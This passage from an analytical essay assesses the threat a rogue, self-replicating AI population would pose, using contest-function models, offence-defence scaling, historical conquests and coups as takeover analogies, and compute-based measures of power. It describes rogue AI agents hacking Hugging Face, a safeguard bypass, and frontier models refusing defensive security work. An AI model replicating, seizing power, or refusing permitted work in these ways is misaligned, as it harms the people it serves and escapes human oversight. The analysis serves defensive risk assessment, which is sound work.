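A rogue AI population may devote a much larger share of its resources to the contest than everyone else does. If a population with 1% of the world's resources devotes all of it, and everyone else devotes a tenth of their 99%, the population accounts for 1 / (1 + 9.9), or about 9%, of the total effort. Measuring by share of resources would then understate the danger about ninefold. The error shrinks if people recognise the emergency and commit more of their own resources.

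The objection about recklessness is harder to answer. Suppose a rogue population demands a tenth of the world's compute and threatens a catastrophe if governments refuse. Governments value the status quo at 100, giving in at 90 and a catastrophe at 0, and think the population would carry out its threat with probability p. Refusing is worth 100 × (1 − p), so they do better to give in if p is above 10%. They can't make the same kind of threat against a population that doesn't mind being destroyed. They might still refuse, because giving in would invite another demand. Symmetry fails here because both sides can lose, so one side's loss isn't always the other's gain.

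A rogue population's best strategy would be a surprise attack. Defenders could in principle do the same and strike first, but only if they knew that the population existed and where to find it, whereas the population would have no trouble finding them.

Defenders may also copy a strategy too slowly. If both sides' resources grow at the same rate, a rogue population that starts with 0.1% of world power stays at 0.1%. If its resources double each year relative to the defenders', its share passes 5% in less than six years. A brief failure to copy therefore does little harm, but one that lasts for years could erase a very large initial lead.

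### Whether the defenders' AI works for them

Defenders and a rogue population may be running the same models. An input that misleads one copy will probably mislead another, so the rogue population could test attacks on its own copies before using them against the defenders' copies. And if training gave every copy of a model the same unwanted goal, the defenders' copies might help the rogue ones.

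Faulty defending systems are more dangerous if they join the rogue population than if they stop working. Suppose a rogue population has 0.1% of world power, and systems that hold 1% of the defenders' power join it. Its share rises to about 1.1%, eleven times what it was. If those systems stopped working instead, its share would hardly change.

Defenders can reduce the risk by using models from several developers, having one model check another's work, and giving each system only the access it needs. The break-in at Hugging Face was an unplanned example of relying on a different developer's model, since the attacking agents ran on OpenAI's models and Hugging Face analysed the attack with GLM-5.2. Variety helps less if developers train their models on similar data with similar methods, as many do.

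Bruce Schneier reports in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* that Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after trying frontier models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which refused because their developers restrict security work. The same questions can serve an attacker or a defender, and a model often has no way to distinguish the two. Anthropic acknowledged in June 2026 that many users found the safeguards on its Fable 5 model too broad.

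A rogue population would not have this trouble. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test by SaferAI, a non-profit, in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it was given. As Hugging Face found, defenders can use unrestricted open-weight models too, but they then lose the few months' lead that the best closed models would give them.

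Developers can instead give trusted defenders special access. Anthropic did this with Mythos, the more capable version of Fable. According to Syzov (2026), in a Ukrainian report on the security industry, it offered a preview to about 50 companies in April 2026 and later extended access to about 150 organisations in 15 countries. This protects the organisations on the list and anyone who uses their software. Schneier thinks Hugging Face, an American company with French origins, was probably not eligible for the special access that some American firms have. A longer list would cover more defenders, but would also give a thief or a dishonest employee more places to gain access to the model.

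Defenders also have to obey the law. "While defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not", Edgard Capdevielle, the head of the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media. He was talking about human attackers, but the point applies equally to a rogue population. A rogue copy can break into somebody else's computer without permission, but a company that finds it there generally needs the owner's permission or a legal order to remove it, and the next copy may be in another country.

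The law also helps defenders, who can buy chips openly, hire people, share evidence and ask a court to seize a machine, while a rogue population has to operate mostly in secret. Much of the best protection, such as fixing flaws in one's own software, needs nobody's permission. Governments could also give defensive AI systems wider powers in an emergency, though a system authorized to enter any computer would be dangerous if it malfunctioned or someone misused it.

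### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Governments can also take models away from defenders. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company had to switch off both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

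According to Anthropic, the order gave no details, but the government seemed worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration and said that it uncovered only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that Amazon executives and National Security Agency reviewers had raised the concern.

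The security industry protested within days. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the order. *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that more than 100 experts had signed by June 15, and *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026) reported nearly 150 a day later. The signatories said that taking the best tools away from defenders without good reason was dangerous while America's adversaries were advancing quickly, and that Chinese models were only months behind American ones.

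The department withdrew its order on June 30, after 18 days. The next day, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* that both models were expected to return.

An order like this lowers D but not R, because it can't reach an escaped copy or an open-weight model running on somebody's own machine. The case for the order is strongest when the threat comes from human attackers who rely on the company's service, because the order cuts them off too.

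It is less clear how much protection the world lost in those 18 days. The signatories also wrote that Mythos was "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that many of them regularly used other models for security work. If so, attackers and defenders both had alternatives, and the order did little good but also less harm than the protest might suggest. It may have a greater effect on later decisions, because a developer that fears losing its whole product may prefer a model that refuses too much. Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research".

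### Putting the best AI on defence

In an August 2026 essay, Schneier argues from the Hugging Face break-in that the abilities involved are not exclusive to a few American companies. He says smaller open models can match frontier ones when good software coordinates them, and American companies lead by a few months at most. He therefore thinks export controls, restricted releases and even pauses in research are futile. Since nobody can build a model that is good at defence but bad at attack, he thinks the remaining option is to make sure defenders have the best models. He wants the US government to state clearly that it will not ban models for being good at security work.

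He adds that AI now writes much of the world's software, and that newer models will attack what older models wrote. A defender who stops upgrading gets weaker relative to attackers even if nothing else changes. This is a practical argument for the relative view, because safety then depends on keeping a lead that is never permanent.

Schneier goes too far in calling all controls futile. A delay of a few months gives people valuable time to prepare, even though it can't be a permanent barrier, and AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as this kind of delay. His claim about smaller models also conflicts with part of his conclusion. If good software can make up for a weaker model, defenders gain less from having access to the best model, and more of their advantage has to come from how many copies they can run.

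Others share his basic judgement. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a June warning by the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. He reads it as an admission that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking tools from people who would misuse them. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), technology companies wrote in a joint letter in August that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses. The companies also wrote that they expected more attacks, and more complicated ones, in the coming months.

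Having the best AI does not guarantee using it in time. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations, though the Five Eyes agencies had warned that the threat was only months away.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the updates had reached users. Firefox's developers were ahead on these flaws, having already found and fixed them, but users were still vulnerable until they received the new version. A larger share of the world's chips would not have protected them in the meantime.

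## How unequal resources decide a conflict

In many contests, the side with far more resources nearly always wins, but in others, extra resources help much less. Economists describe these differences with contest functions, formulas that calculate each opponent's chance of winning from the resources of both.

### When the ratio counts

The economist Gordon Tullock devised the best-known contest function to study how people compete for favours from governments. With R for the rogue population's resources and D for the defenders', it is

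p = R^m / (R^m + D^m)

where p is the population's chance of winning. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, points out that contests of this kind also include wars, lawsuits and election campaigns, and that p can equally mean the share of a prize that one side ends up with. The exponent m, his "mass effect parameter", sets how much a side gains by having more than its opponent.

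| Rogue share of all resources | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.1% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 25% | 10% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A population with 1% of the resources wins about one contest in 11 if m is 0.5, but about one in 10,000 if m is 2. If m is 1, its chance of winning equals its share of the resources, which is also the average result under the strategy-stealing assumption. The appropriate m is low for contests that luck can decide and high for those in which a small advantage leads to bigger ones.

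The relative threshold r* follows from m once people decide how much risk they will accept. If they will accept a chance P* of losing, rearranging Tullock's formula gives

r* = [P* / (1 − P*)]^(1/m)

For a P* of 1%, the threshold is a ratio R/D of about 0.01% at m = 0.5, 1% at m = 1 and 10% at m = 2. Two people who disagree only about m could therefore differ a thousandfold on how big a dangerous population has to be.

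Nobody knows the right value of m. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya sort the theoretical arguments for contest functions into four types, and find that all four can produce the family that includes Tullock's formula. That is a good reason to take the formula's shape seriously, but it doesn't determine m. Estimating m would require records of similar contests, and no contest with a rogue population has happened yet.

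In this formula, R and D are the resources each side commits to the contest. If a population commits all of its 1% and everyone else commits a tenth of their 99%, as in the previous section's example, the population's chance of winning at m = 2 rises from 0.01% to about 1%.

### When the gap counts

Tullock's formula has an odd implication, which Hirshleifer found unrealistic. A side that commits nothing loses everything, however little its opponent commits. Real losers often keep something, because it costs the winner time and money to find and take all of it. He proposed an alternative in which the difference between the two sides counts and the ratio doesn't:

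p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(D − R)))

Here k sets how decisive a given gap is. The table uses k = 0.04, a value from Hirshleifer's examples, and keeps the rogue share at 1%.

| R | D | Ratio form (m = 1) | Difference form (k = 0.04) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.5 | 1% | 12% |
| 1 | 99 | 1% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 198 | 1% | 0.04% |

If both sides grow at the same rate, their chances of winning don't change in the ratio form, but in the difference form the smaller side's chances fall toward zero. Ewerhart and Sun, in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, trace the two forms to different assumptions about luck. In the ratio form, luck multiplies each side's effort, so its effect grows with the contest. In the difference form, luck adds or subtracts an amount that doesn't depend on effort, and that amount matters less as the gap between the sides widens. They consider either assumption plausible, depending on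 the application.

Hirshleifer expects the ratio form to fit a near-ideal battlefield, with no special terrain, full information and weapons that keep working. The difference form fits better where the loser has refuges, information is poor, and the winner gets tired or distracted. A rogue population scattered across hijacked machines in many countries is much closer to the second case. If the 1% population in the middle row committed nothing, p would still be 1.9%, because the limits on the defenders protect the population and its own effort hardly matters. Here p is naturally read as the share of the machines that the population keeps, so the defenders win but some copies survive as a lasting nuisance.

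Under the difference form, one side may also choose to commit nothing. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, one contestant values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first commits about 66 units of effort and the second commits none, yet the second still gets 6.7% of the prize. Governments that saw a rogue population as a minor problem might also commit nothing against a few million infected household devices, however rich those governments were. The example assumes that each extra unit of effort costs the same, and Hirshleifer notes that rising costs could keep both sides in the contest.

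### Defending many targets

Defenders don't have just one contest to win. They have to protect thousands of hospitals, power stations, laboratories and datacentres, and a rogue population can choose among them. If each of 1,000 independent targets has a 0.1% chance of falling, the chance that at least one falls is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

On average one target falls. The chance that ten or more fall is only about one in nine million.

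Whether 63% is alarming depends on how much damage one loss can do. If the targets are companies' servers, a loss costs somebody money, and the owner can shut the machines down and rebuild them. Even a steady series of such losses might be only a nuisance. If a single loss can spread without limit, as the release of a contagious disease could, the chance of a catastrophe may be close to 63%. Some catastrophes would need many losses at once, and independent failures would almost never produce one. An example is a blackout that lasts for months because most regional grids have failed together.

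But failures are often not independent. If all 1,000 targets ran the same software and could fall only through the same flaw, there would be a 0.1% chance of losing all 1,000, and otherwise none would fall. The average loss would still be one target, as it is when failures are independent. Shared weaknesses make it less likely that any target falls but far more likely that all of them do, so they are most dangerous when a catastrophe requires many losses.

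The attacker can also concentrate its resources on one target. Suppose the defenders spread 99 units of resources evenly over 1,000 targets, and a population with 1 unit, or 1% of the total, uses all of it to attack one of them. Only 0.099 units protect that target, so the attacker is about ten times stronger there, and at m = 1 the attack succeeds with a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.099), or 91%.

Having many targets to protect is a serious problem for defences that can't be in two places at once, such as guards or a security team, but a much smaller one for a software patch, which protects every machine that installs it. A large number of targets also does little to help an attacker whose chance of success at each one is close to zero, as Aum Shinrikyo's was with its biological weapons.

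### What changes as both sides invest more

The offence-defence balance is how much a defender must spend to cancel a given amount spent on attack. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that this balance may change as both sides invest more, even if the ratio between their investments stays the same. If $3 million of attack just overcomes $1 million of defence, $6 million may be too little to overcome $2 million, or more than enough. The single ratio people often give for the balance can therefore be wrong at other levels of spending.

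One of their two main examples is the search for zero days, software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. Suppose a system has N flaws. The attacker spends effort A and the defender spends effort D, each unit of effort finds one flaw, and the two sides search independently. The number of zero days the attacker can expect is

S = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first part is how many flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the fraction that the defender has missed. Take a system with 1,000 flaws and an attacker who always accounts for 1% of the total effort:

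| Attacker's effort | Defender's effort | Expected zero days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 495 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 891 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 990 | 0.1 |
| 11 | 1,089 | 0 |

At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, so the attacker gains from more searching. Later the defender has found nearly all the flaws, leaving almost nothing to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. A population with 1% of the effort is most dangerous about halfway down the table and harmless at the bottom, so no single value of r* fits it at every level of investment.

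Their other main example is a ground invasion. An attacker who faces a thin defensive line can mass troops at a weak point and break through. If both armies grow, the breakthroughs get bigger for a while, until the defender has enough troops to hold the whole front. In 1940 Germany went around the Maginot Line, a line of French fortifications that, partly because of their cost, stopped short of the Belgian border. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defence would have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

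They give four conditions that together produce the pattern:

- full protection of any one point stops an attack there;
- the defender can eventually protect every point fully;
- before that stage, the attacker can find a point with too little protection;
- the attack as a whole gets somewhere if it succeeds at one point, and fails if it succeeds at none.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition, because interceptors sometimes miss and large numbers of them would get in one another's way. Suppose each interceptor has a 70% chance of hitting, the defender fires two at every missile, and every missile that gets through strikes its target. Then 9% get through, which means 9 strikes from 100 missiles and 90 from 1,000. A bigger contest therefore favours the attacker, even when the ratio of interceptors to missiles stays the same.

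The zero-day model is probably too favourable to defenders. It assumes that no new flaws appear during the search, although companies release new code every day. It also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, which ignores delays like the one that left Firefox users exposed. Garfinkel and Dafoe say that defenders would have the decisive advantage only if they could find the great majority of their flaws faster than new ones appeared. However, if both sides search with similar AI models, they will tend to find the same flaws, which favours the defender.

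Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogen attacks for later work. Stopping each attempt separately, for example by screening every DNA order, looks like missile defence, because some fraction of attempts will get through. Cleaner indoor air and masks for everyone look more like a front line defended without gaps.

### Lanchester's laws

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, worked out two laws of combat around the time of the First World War. The linear law applies when each fighter can take on only one opponent at a time, as with swords. An army's strength is then its quality multiplied by its numbers. The square law applies when everyone can fire at anyone. Each side then loses fighters at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it, so an army's strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers.

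If defenders outnumber a rogue population by 99 to 1, each rogue AI has to be 99 times as effective as a defender for the population to match them under the linear law, and 9,801 times as effective under the square law. Chance plays no part in either law. Hirshleifer treats Lanchester's theory as the extreme case of the ratio form, in which m is infinite and the stronger side always wins.

Defenders benefit from the square law only if they fight together. Even under that law, a rogue population that could fight 99 opponents of its own size one at a time would need to be only 99 times as effective as they are. Companies that don't tell one another about attacks may therefore be losing much of their advantage in numbers. The comparison is only approximate, though, because a company that survives a break-in can restore its systems, and a rogue population can start new copies in minutes.

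### Both views in one frame

Contest functions make it possible to state the absolute and relative views as answers to the same question: how much does more defence reduce the chance of a catastrophe? Let P be that chance over a year, for a rogue population of a given size and ability. Economists would measure the effect of defence as an elasticity,

ε = −(% change in P) / (% change in D)

for a small change in D. If ε is 1, then 1% more defence reduces the chance of a catastrophe by about 1%.

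The threshold is absolute if ε is close to zero, because more defence then hardly helps once the population's ability c reaches c*. The threshold is relative if ε is large, because enough defence then makes even a very capable population safe to live with.

In the ratio form, ε = m(1 − p), which is roughly m when the population is weak. If a population starts with a 1% share, doubling the defenders' resources cuts its chance of winning from 9.1% to 6.6% at m = 0.5, from 1% to 0.5% at m = 1, and from 0.01% to 0.0025% at m = 2. The absolute view is therefore most accurate when m is very low.

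An absolute threshold can also arise without a low m. Suppose there are 1,000 independent targets, each with an initial 1% chance of falling, and losing any one would be a catastrophe. At m = 1, ten times the defence cuts each target's chance of falling to about 0.1%.

| Defence, as a multiple of the starting level | Chance that a given target falls | Chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | Almost 100% |
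| 2 | 0.5% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 1% |

Doubling the defences here achieves almost nothing, so anyone who had tried only that would reasonably conclude that the population was dangerous whatever people did. A hundredfold increase would show that the danger does depend on the level of defence. The same population can therefore be past an absolute threshold in practice, because nobody is likely to pay for defences that large, but past only a relative threshold in principle.

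Adding a different kind of defence may also help much more than adding to an existing one. In the table, a vaccine or a stock of masks that made each loss survivable would help more than having a thousand times as many guards. As with biological weapons, D should count only the resources that help against the threat.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Tiny forces have sometimes beaten enormous ones. In an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo uses three such cases to argue that a small AI system might take over the world without first becoming stronger than everyone else combined.

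Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, and more than 200,000 lived in its capital, Tenochtitlán. Cortés took the emperor hostage and ruled through him for a time. He defeated a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him, and added the survivors to his army. In 1520 the people of the capital rose up and drove the Spaniards out, killing many of them. Cortés came back the following year and took the city.

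Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and a plague. He ambushed the emperor at a meeting, held him hostage for months, and then had him killed. He then allied with some of the Inca generals to take the capital, Cuzco. A later Inca ruler rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but could not retake the city. The Spanish did not gain complete control until 1572.

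Kokotajlo's third example is Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who set out to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. He had largely succeeded by 1513, usually fighting with about 1,000 European soldiers. In several battles his enemies had more cannons, and he had no plague or civil war to help him.

If a force with 1% of the resources had a 1% chance of winning, three such victories in a row would be a one-in-a-million event. Kokotajlo thinks that technology explains only part of the success. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés' equipment and training would have conquered Mexico. He guesses that the conquerors also had more skill in strategy and diplomacy, which they got from experience. The Portuguese had spent over a century seizing ports around Africa, while the Inca emperor had never met anyone like Pizarro. Kokotajlo says that he is not a historian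 and that the cases don't prove anything about AI.

Some readers replied that disease was the main cause of these conquests, citing the popular histories *Guns, Germs, and Steel* and *1493*. Kokotajlo accepts that it probably helped in Mexico and Peru, mainly by causing chaos that the Spaniards could exploit. But smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had held their emperor captive and fled the city, and it killed his allies as well as his enemies. Disease can't explain Afonso's conquests. It better explains Peru, where it arrived before the Spaniards, and the following decades, when the local population had fallen too far to resist new settlers.

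Historians make the more damaging objection that the Spaniards were only a small part of the army that won. The archaeologist David Carballo, writing for Oxford University Press (2021), rejects the story that 500 Spaniards brought down the Aztec empire, because it leaves out tens of thousands of Mesoamerican warriors, guides and translators. In another article for Oxford University Press, the historian Matthew Restall argues that the empire was partly destroyed from within. The roughly 1,000 Spaniards present when the siege ended were far from controlling Mexico. Campaigns in and around the former empire continued for another 26 years, and local allies outnumbered the Spaniards in those too.

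Kokotajlo's own figures support this objection. In the final assault, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. The Spaniards were 0.2% to 0.6% of all the fighters, but together with their allies they were 21% to 72%. If we count the allies, an ordinary contest function can explain who won.

Cortés's case is still worrying, because two years earlier a count of soldiers would have put his share of military power in Mexico far below 21%. He raised it by allying with people who already hated Aztec rule, and the Spaniards later broke their treaties with those people and ruled over them. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI takeover might similarly begin with some people using AI advisers to defeat others, and end with the advisers in charge. In that case, a rogue population's own chips and money would be a poor measure of its power,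 because the allies it could win over would matter more.

A rogue population would probably find it harder to recruit allies than Cortés did. Governments know what happened to the Aztecs and the Incas, and a group that openly allied itself with a rogue AI could lose access to banks, markets and legal protection. Secret help is more plausible, especially from people who don't know whom they are working for.

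### Coups with a few hundred soldiers

Coups are a more common example of a small force taking over something much larger. *The Barrel of a Gun* (First, 1970), a study of military power in newly independent African states, describes several. In Ghana, 500 soldiers from an army of 10,000 overthrew the government in 1966. In Dahomey, now Benin, 60 paratroopers did so in 1967. Colonel Joseph Mobutu took the Congolese capital in 1960 with 200 men, more than anyone else controlled there at the time. Two bridges over the Nile command Khartoum, so the unit that got its guns there first controlled the Sudanese capital.

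Small forces also fail. In 1967 a Ghanaian lieutenant attempted another coup with much the same plan as the previous one, but failed. In 1936 more than 1,000 Japanese soldiers occupied a large part of central Tokyo, but gave up within days after the emperor ordered the army to put them down.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. Plotters usually do this by convincing those forces that the coup has already won. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that a coup is more like a coordination game than a battle, because each officer tries to join the side that the others will join. Orbach's review of the book, *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), describes its example of the Soviet Union in 1991. The plotters had far more force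 than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but Yeltsin's side persuaded the public and the army that the plotters were weak and their soldiers were deserting. The plotters called off their attack on the parliament because they were almost certain that the troops would disobey.

Orbach agrees with much of this but thinks Singh dismisses ideology and civilians too easily. Seven of Singh's eight detailed case studies come from Ghana. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters seized a major television station and announced that they had won, as Singh would have advised. The president responded by addressing the nation through an aide's iPhone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. Faking a victory is much harder when people have many sources of news.

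Officers who join the likely winner in a coup expect to go on serving in an army run by people they know. They would have much less reason to join a rogue AI, even if it were very good at faking news, unless it hid behind a human leader. Forethought worries instead that armies will replace soldiers with autonomous weapons. Somebody who hacked those weapons, or had secretly built loyalty into them, would not need to persuade any soldiers. Forethought's report concentrates on coups by people, but it adds that AI systems with hidden aims of their own might help with a coup and then take power for themselves.

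The winners in these cases had small shares of the resources that are easiest to count. They had much larger shares of something else.

| Case | Size of the winners' own force | What they held when it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Cortés, 1521 | 0.2–0.6% of the fighters at Tenochtitlán | An alliance with 21–72% of the fighters |
| Pizarro, 1532 | 168 soldiers in an empire larger than the Aztecs' | The emperor |
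| Afonso, by 1513 | About 1,000 European soldiers | The ports that controlled trade |
| Mobutu, 1960 | 200 soldiers | The largest force under one person's control in the capital |
| Ghana, 1966 | 5% of the army | The government, before the other 95% intervened |

A rogue population with 1% of the world's computing power, spread over millions of household devices, might hold no strategically important position. A population with a thousandth of that computing power could be far stronger if it were running inside a leading AI developer or an army's control system.

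## Compute and skilled labour as measures of power

Comparing a rogue population's power with the defenders' requires a unit that applies to both. The number of copies is probably the worst option, though most people would start with it. Computing power is better, and the skilled work that a given amount of computing power can do is better still, but much harder to estimate.

### Why counting copies is misleading

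*AI 2027 – Rogue Replication Timeline* estimates the size of a rogue AI population. It is an alternative version of *AI 2027*, a forecast of AI progress written as a story. In it, somebody releases an open-weight model in mid-2026 that can copy itself across rented servers. Some people run the model carelessly and others set it loose on purpose, often giving it money to start with. The rogue population reaches about 100,000 instances by November 2026, about 1 million in early 2027 and 1.7 million by mid-2027.

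No such population was known as of November 2026. The scenario was more accurate about when models would become able to replicate on their own. It placed the first such model in early 2026 and an open-weight one about six months later. The tests described earlier fit that timing fairly well, with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and the open-weight GLM-5.2 by October.

Most of the scenario's rogue AIs exist to make money, many of them illegally, so a large number of them should increase fraud and hacking. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* includes polls from June and September 2026 that found no detectable increase in the share of American adults experiencing cyber incidents. This is weak evidence against the existence of a rogue population, since a small or careful one wouldn't show up in a poll.

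Even an accurate count of instances would be a poor measure of the population's power. In November 2026, the scenario has 100,000 instances, of which 70% are earning money, 20% are doing cyberwarfare, 7% have miscellaneous goals and only 3%, or about 3,000, have destructive goals. In early 2027 a much better model, Agent-2, leaks and replaces most of the older ones, so the population's power grows by more than its numbers, which rise tenfold. Later that year a single model, Agent-4, escapes from the leading developer, and governments begin the emergency cooperation that they had not begun in response to 1.7 million weaker instances.

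It also isn't always clear what to count as a copy. A server can use one set of weights to run dozens of agents at once, which could count as one copy or as dozens. Some of those agents may be idle while they wait for a web page to load or for someone to pay them.

### Chips in H100-equivalents

Computing power is easier to add up. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts each AI chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The speeds are for calculations on 8-bit numbers, a compact format that developers now use widely. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion of these calculations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast, so each one counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

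By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). New chips take time to install, so not all of them were running. About 16 million were in use if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing power added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. The world's stock tripled in 2025 to 20 million, so about 13 million were new that year. If 2026 adds 2.5 times as many, the total will be just over 50 million by the end of the year. This extrapolation is close to the growth projected in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which was 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million to about 100 million by the end of 2027.

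All of these totals are rough. Epoch AI's chip estimates have ranges that typically span a factor of two. They also cover only dedicated AI chips from five large designers, so they would not include a population running on hijacked household devices.

The H100-equivalent measures a chip's rated speed, which can differ a lot from the work the chip gets done. Running a model also requires moving its weights out of memory and passing data between chips, and delays in either can leave a fast chip idle. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) therefore compares chips on memory and communication as well as speed. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that, by this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The average H100-equivalent could therefore do almost 1.8 times as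 much agent work at the end of that year as at the start.

This favours whoever buys the newest chips, which will usually be the defenders. A rogue population with 10,000 H100-equivalents of old hardware would be weaker than one with 10,000 actual H100s. It would be weaker still if its compute were spread across a million small devices, each a hundredth as fast as an H100, because a large model would not fit on any one device and home internet connections are too slow for the devices to run it together efficiently.

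### From chips to agents

The amount of work a chip can do also depends on the model it runs. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token takes about two operations for every parameter the model uses. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters per token, and so needs about 200 billion operations for each one, and an H100 runs at 10% of its theoretical speed, or about 200 trillion operations a second. The chip can then produce about 1,000 tokens a second. If each agent needs 50 tokens a second, one chip can run about 20 agents.

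These assumptions are illustrative, and the answer is sensitive to all of them. A model ten times as large would leave room for only two agents per chip. Long tasks reduce the number further, because the chip has to hold in memory what each agent has read.

The scenario's 100,000 instances could therefore need very different amounts of hardware:

| H100-equivalents per instance | Total needed | As a percentage of 50 million |
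|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (20 agents share a chip) | 5,000 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.2% |
| 8 (a very large model serving one agent) | 800,000 | 1.6% |

The same count can correspond to amounts of computing power that differ by a factor of 160. The bottom row would be nearly half of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the scenario's statement that the rogue AIs lack the compute for meaningful self-improvement. The first two rows fit that statement better.

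Counting chips also doesn't measure how much work the models running on them can do. A rogue population that still had its 2025 model in 2027 could run as many agents as before on the same number of H100-equivalents, but the defenders' newer models would finish more tasks with the same number of tokens.

### Human-equivalents

A human-equivalent is the amount of AI work that matches the output of one skilled full-time person at a named task. One way to estimate it is

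H = N × s × h × q

A population of AI agents provides N × s × h × q human-equivalents of skilled labour. N is the number of agents running at once, s is how fast each one works compared with a person, h is its weekly working hours divided by a full-time 40, and q is the quality of its work, where 1 means that an hour of its work at human speed is as useful as a skilled person's hour. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, so h = 168/40 = 4.2. If 1,000 agents work around the clock at twice human speed with a quality of 0.25, they provide 1,000 × 2 × 4.2 × 0.25 = 2,100 human-equivalents.

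The task matters because q varies so much from one task to another. In the tests of research judgement described earlier, Claude Opus 5.5 got more than twice as much out of its experimental compute as the best human attempts did. When choosing between research proposals, Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers less often than other researchers do. Averaging the two results wouldn't help much in predicting how well a population would do at either task.

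Even for a single task, multiplying by N can be badly wrong. Some tasks are beyond a weak model however many copies of it are running. One of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattacks had 32 steps. Suppose that an agent has to get every step right, with the same chance of success at each:

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 | Attempts needed for at least an even chance of one success |
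|---|---|---|
| 99% | 72% | 1 |
| 90% | 3.4% | 20 |
| 50% | 1 in 4.3 billion | About 3 billion |

Twenty copies of the middling model can roughly match one copy of the good one, but no realistic number of copies of the weakest model can. The table overstates the weaker models' chances. It treats attempts as independent, but copies of one model tend to get stuck in the same places. It also leaves out the defenders, who would probably notice a failed attack and fix the weakness before the twentieth attempt.

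The formula also treats speed and the number of agents as interchangeable, so a hundred agents at human speed have the same H as one agent at a hundred times human speed. But if a job is a chain of steps that would take a person a month of non-stop work, the fast agent finishes in about seven hours, while the hundred slower ones may still need the month. That difference could be decisive for a team trying to stop a break-in.

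AI labour speeds up a project less when much of the work is physical. If a project takes 100 hours of planning and 1,000 hours at a laboratory bench, unlimited AI labour could shorten it by at most 9%, unless better planning also reduced the bench work. In the rogue replication scenario, a terrorist group with a cluster of Agent-2 instances still needs several months to develop a pathogen, because its equipment is outdated and it can do only limited laboratory work. The defenders also have their largest advantage in physical work, since they have billions of people who can pull out cables, replace machines and guard buildings.

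### Karnofsky's population argument

Holden Karnofsky made an early argument based on this kind of unit in his 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He argued that AI systems with only human-level ability could still overpower humanity because there could be so many of them. Other writers had focused on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

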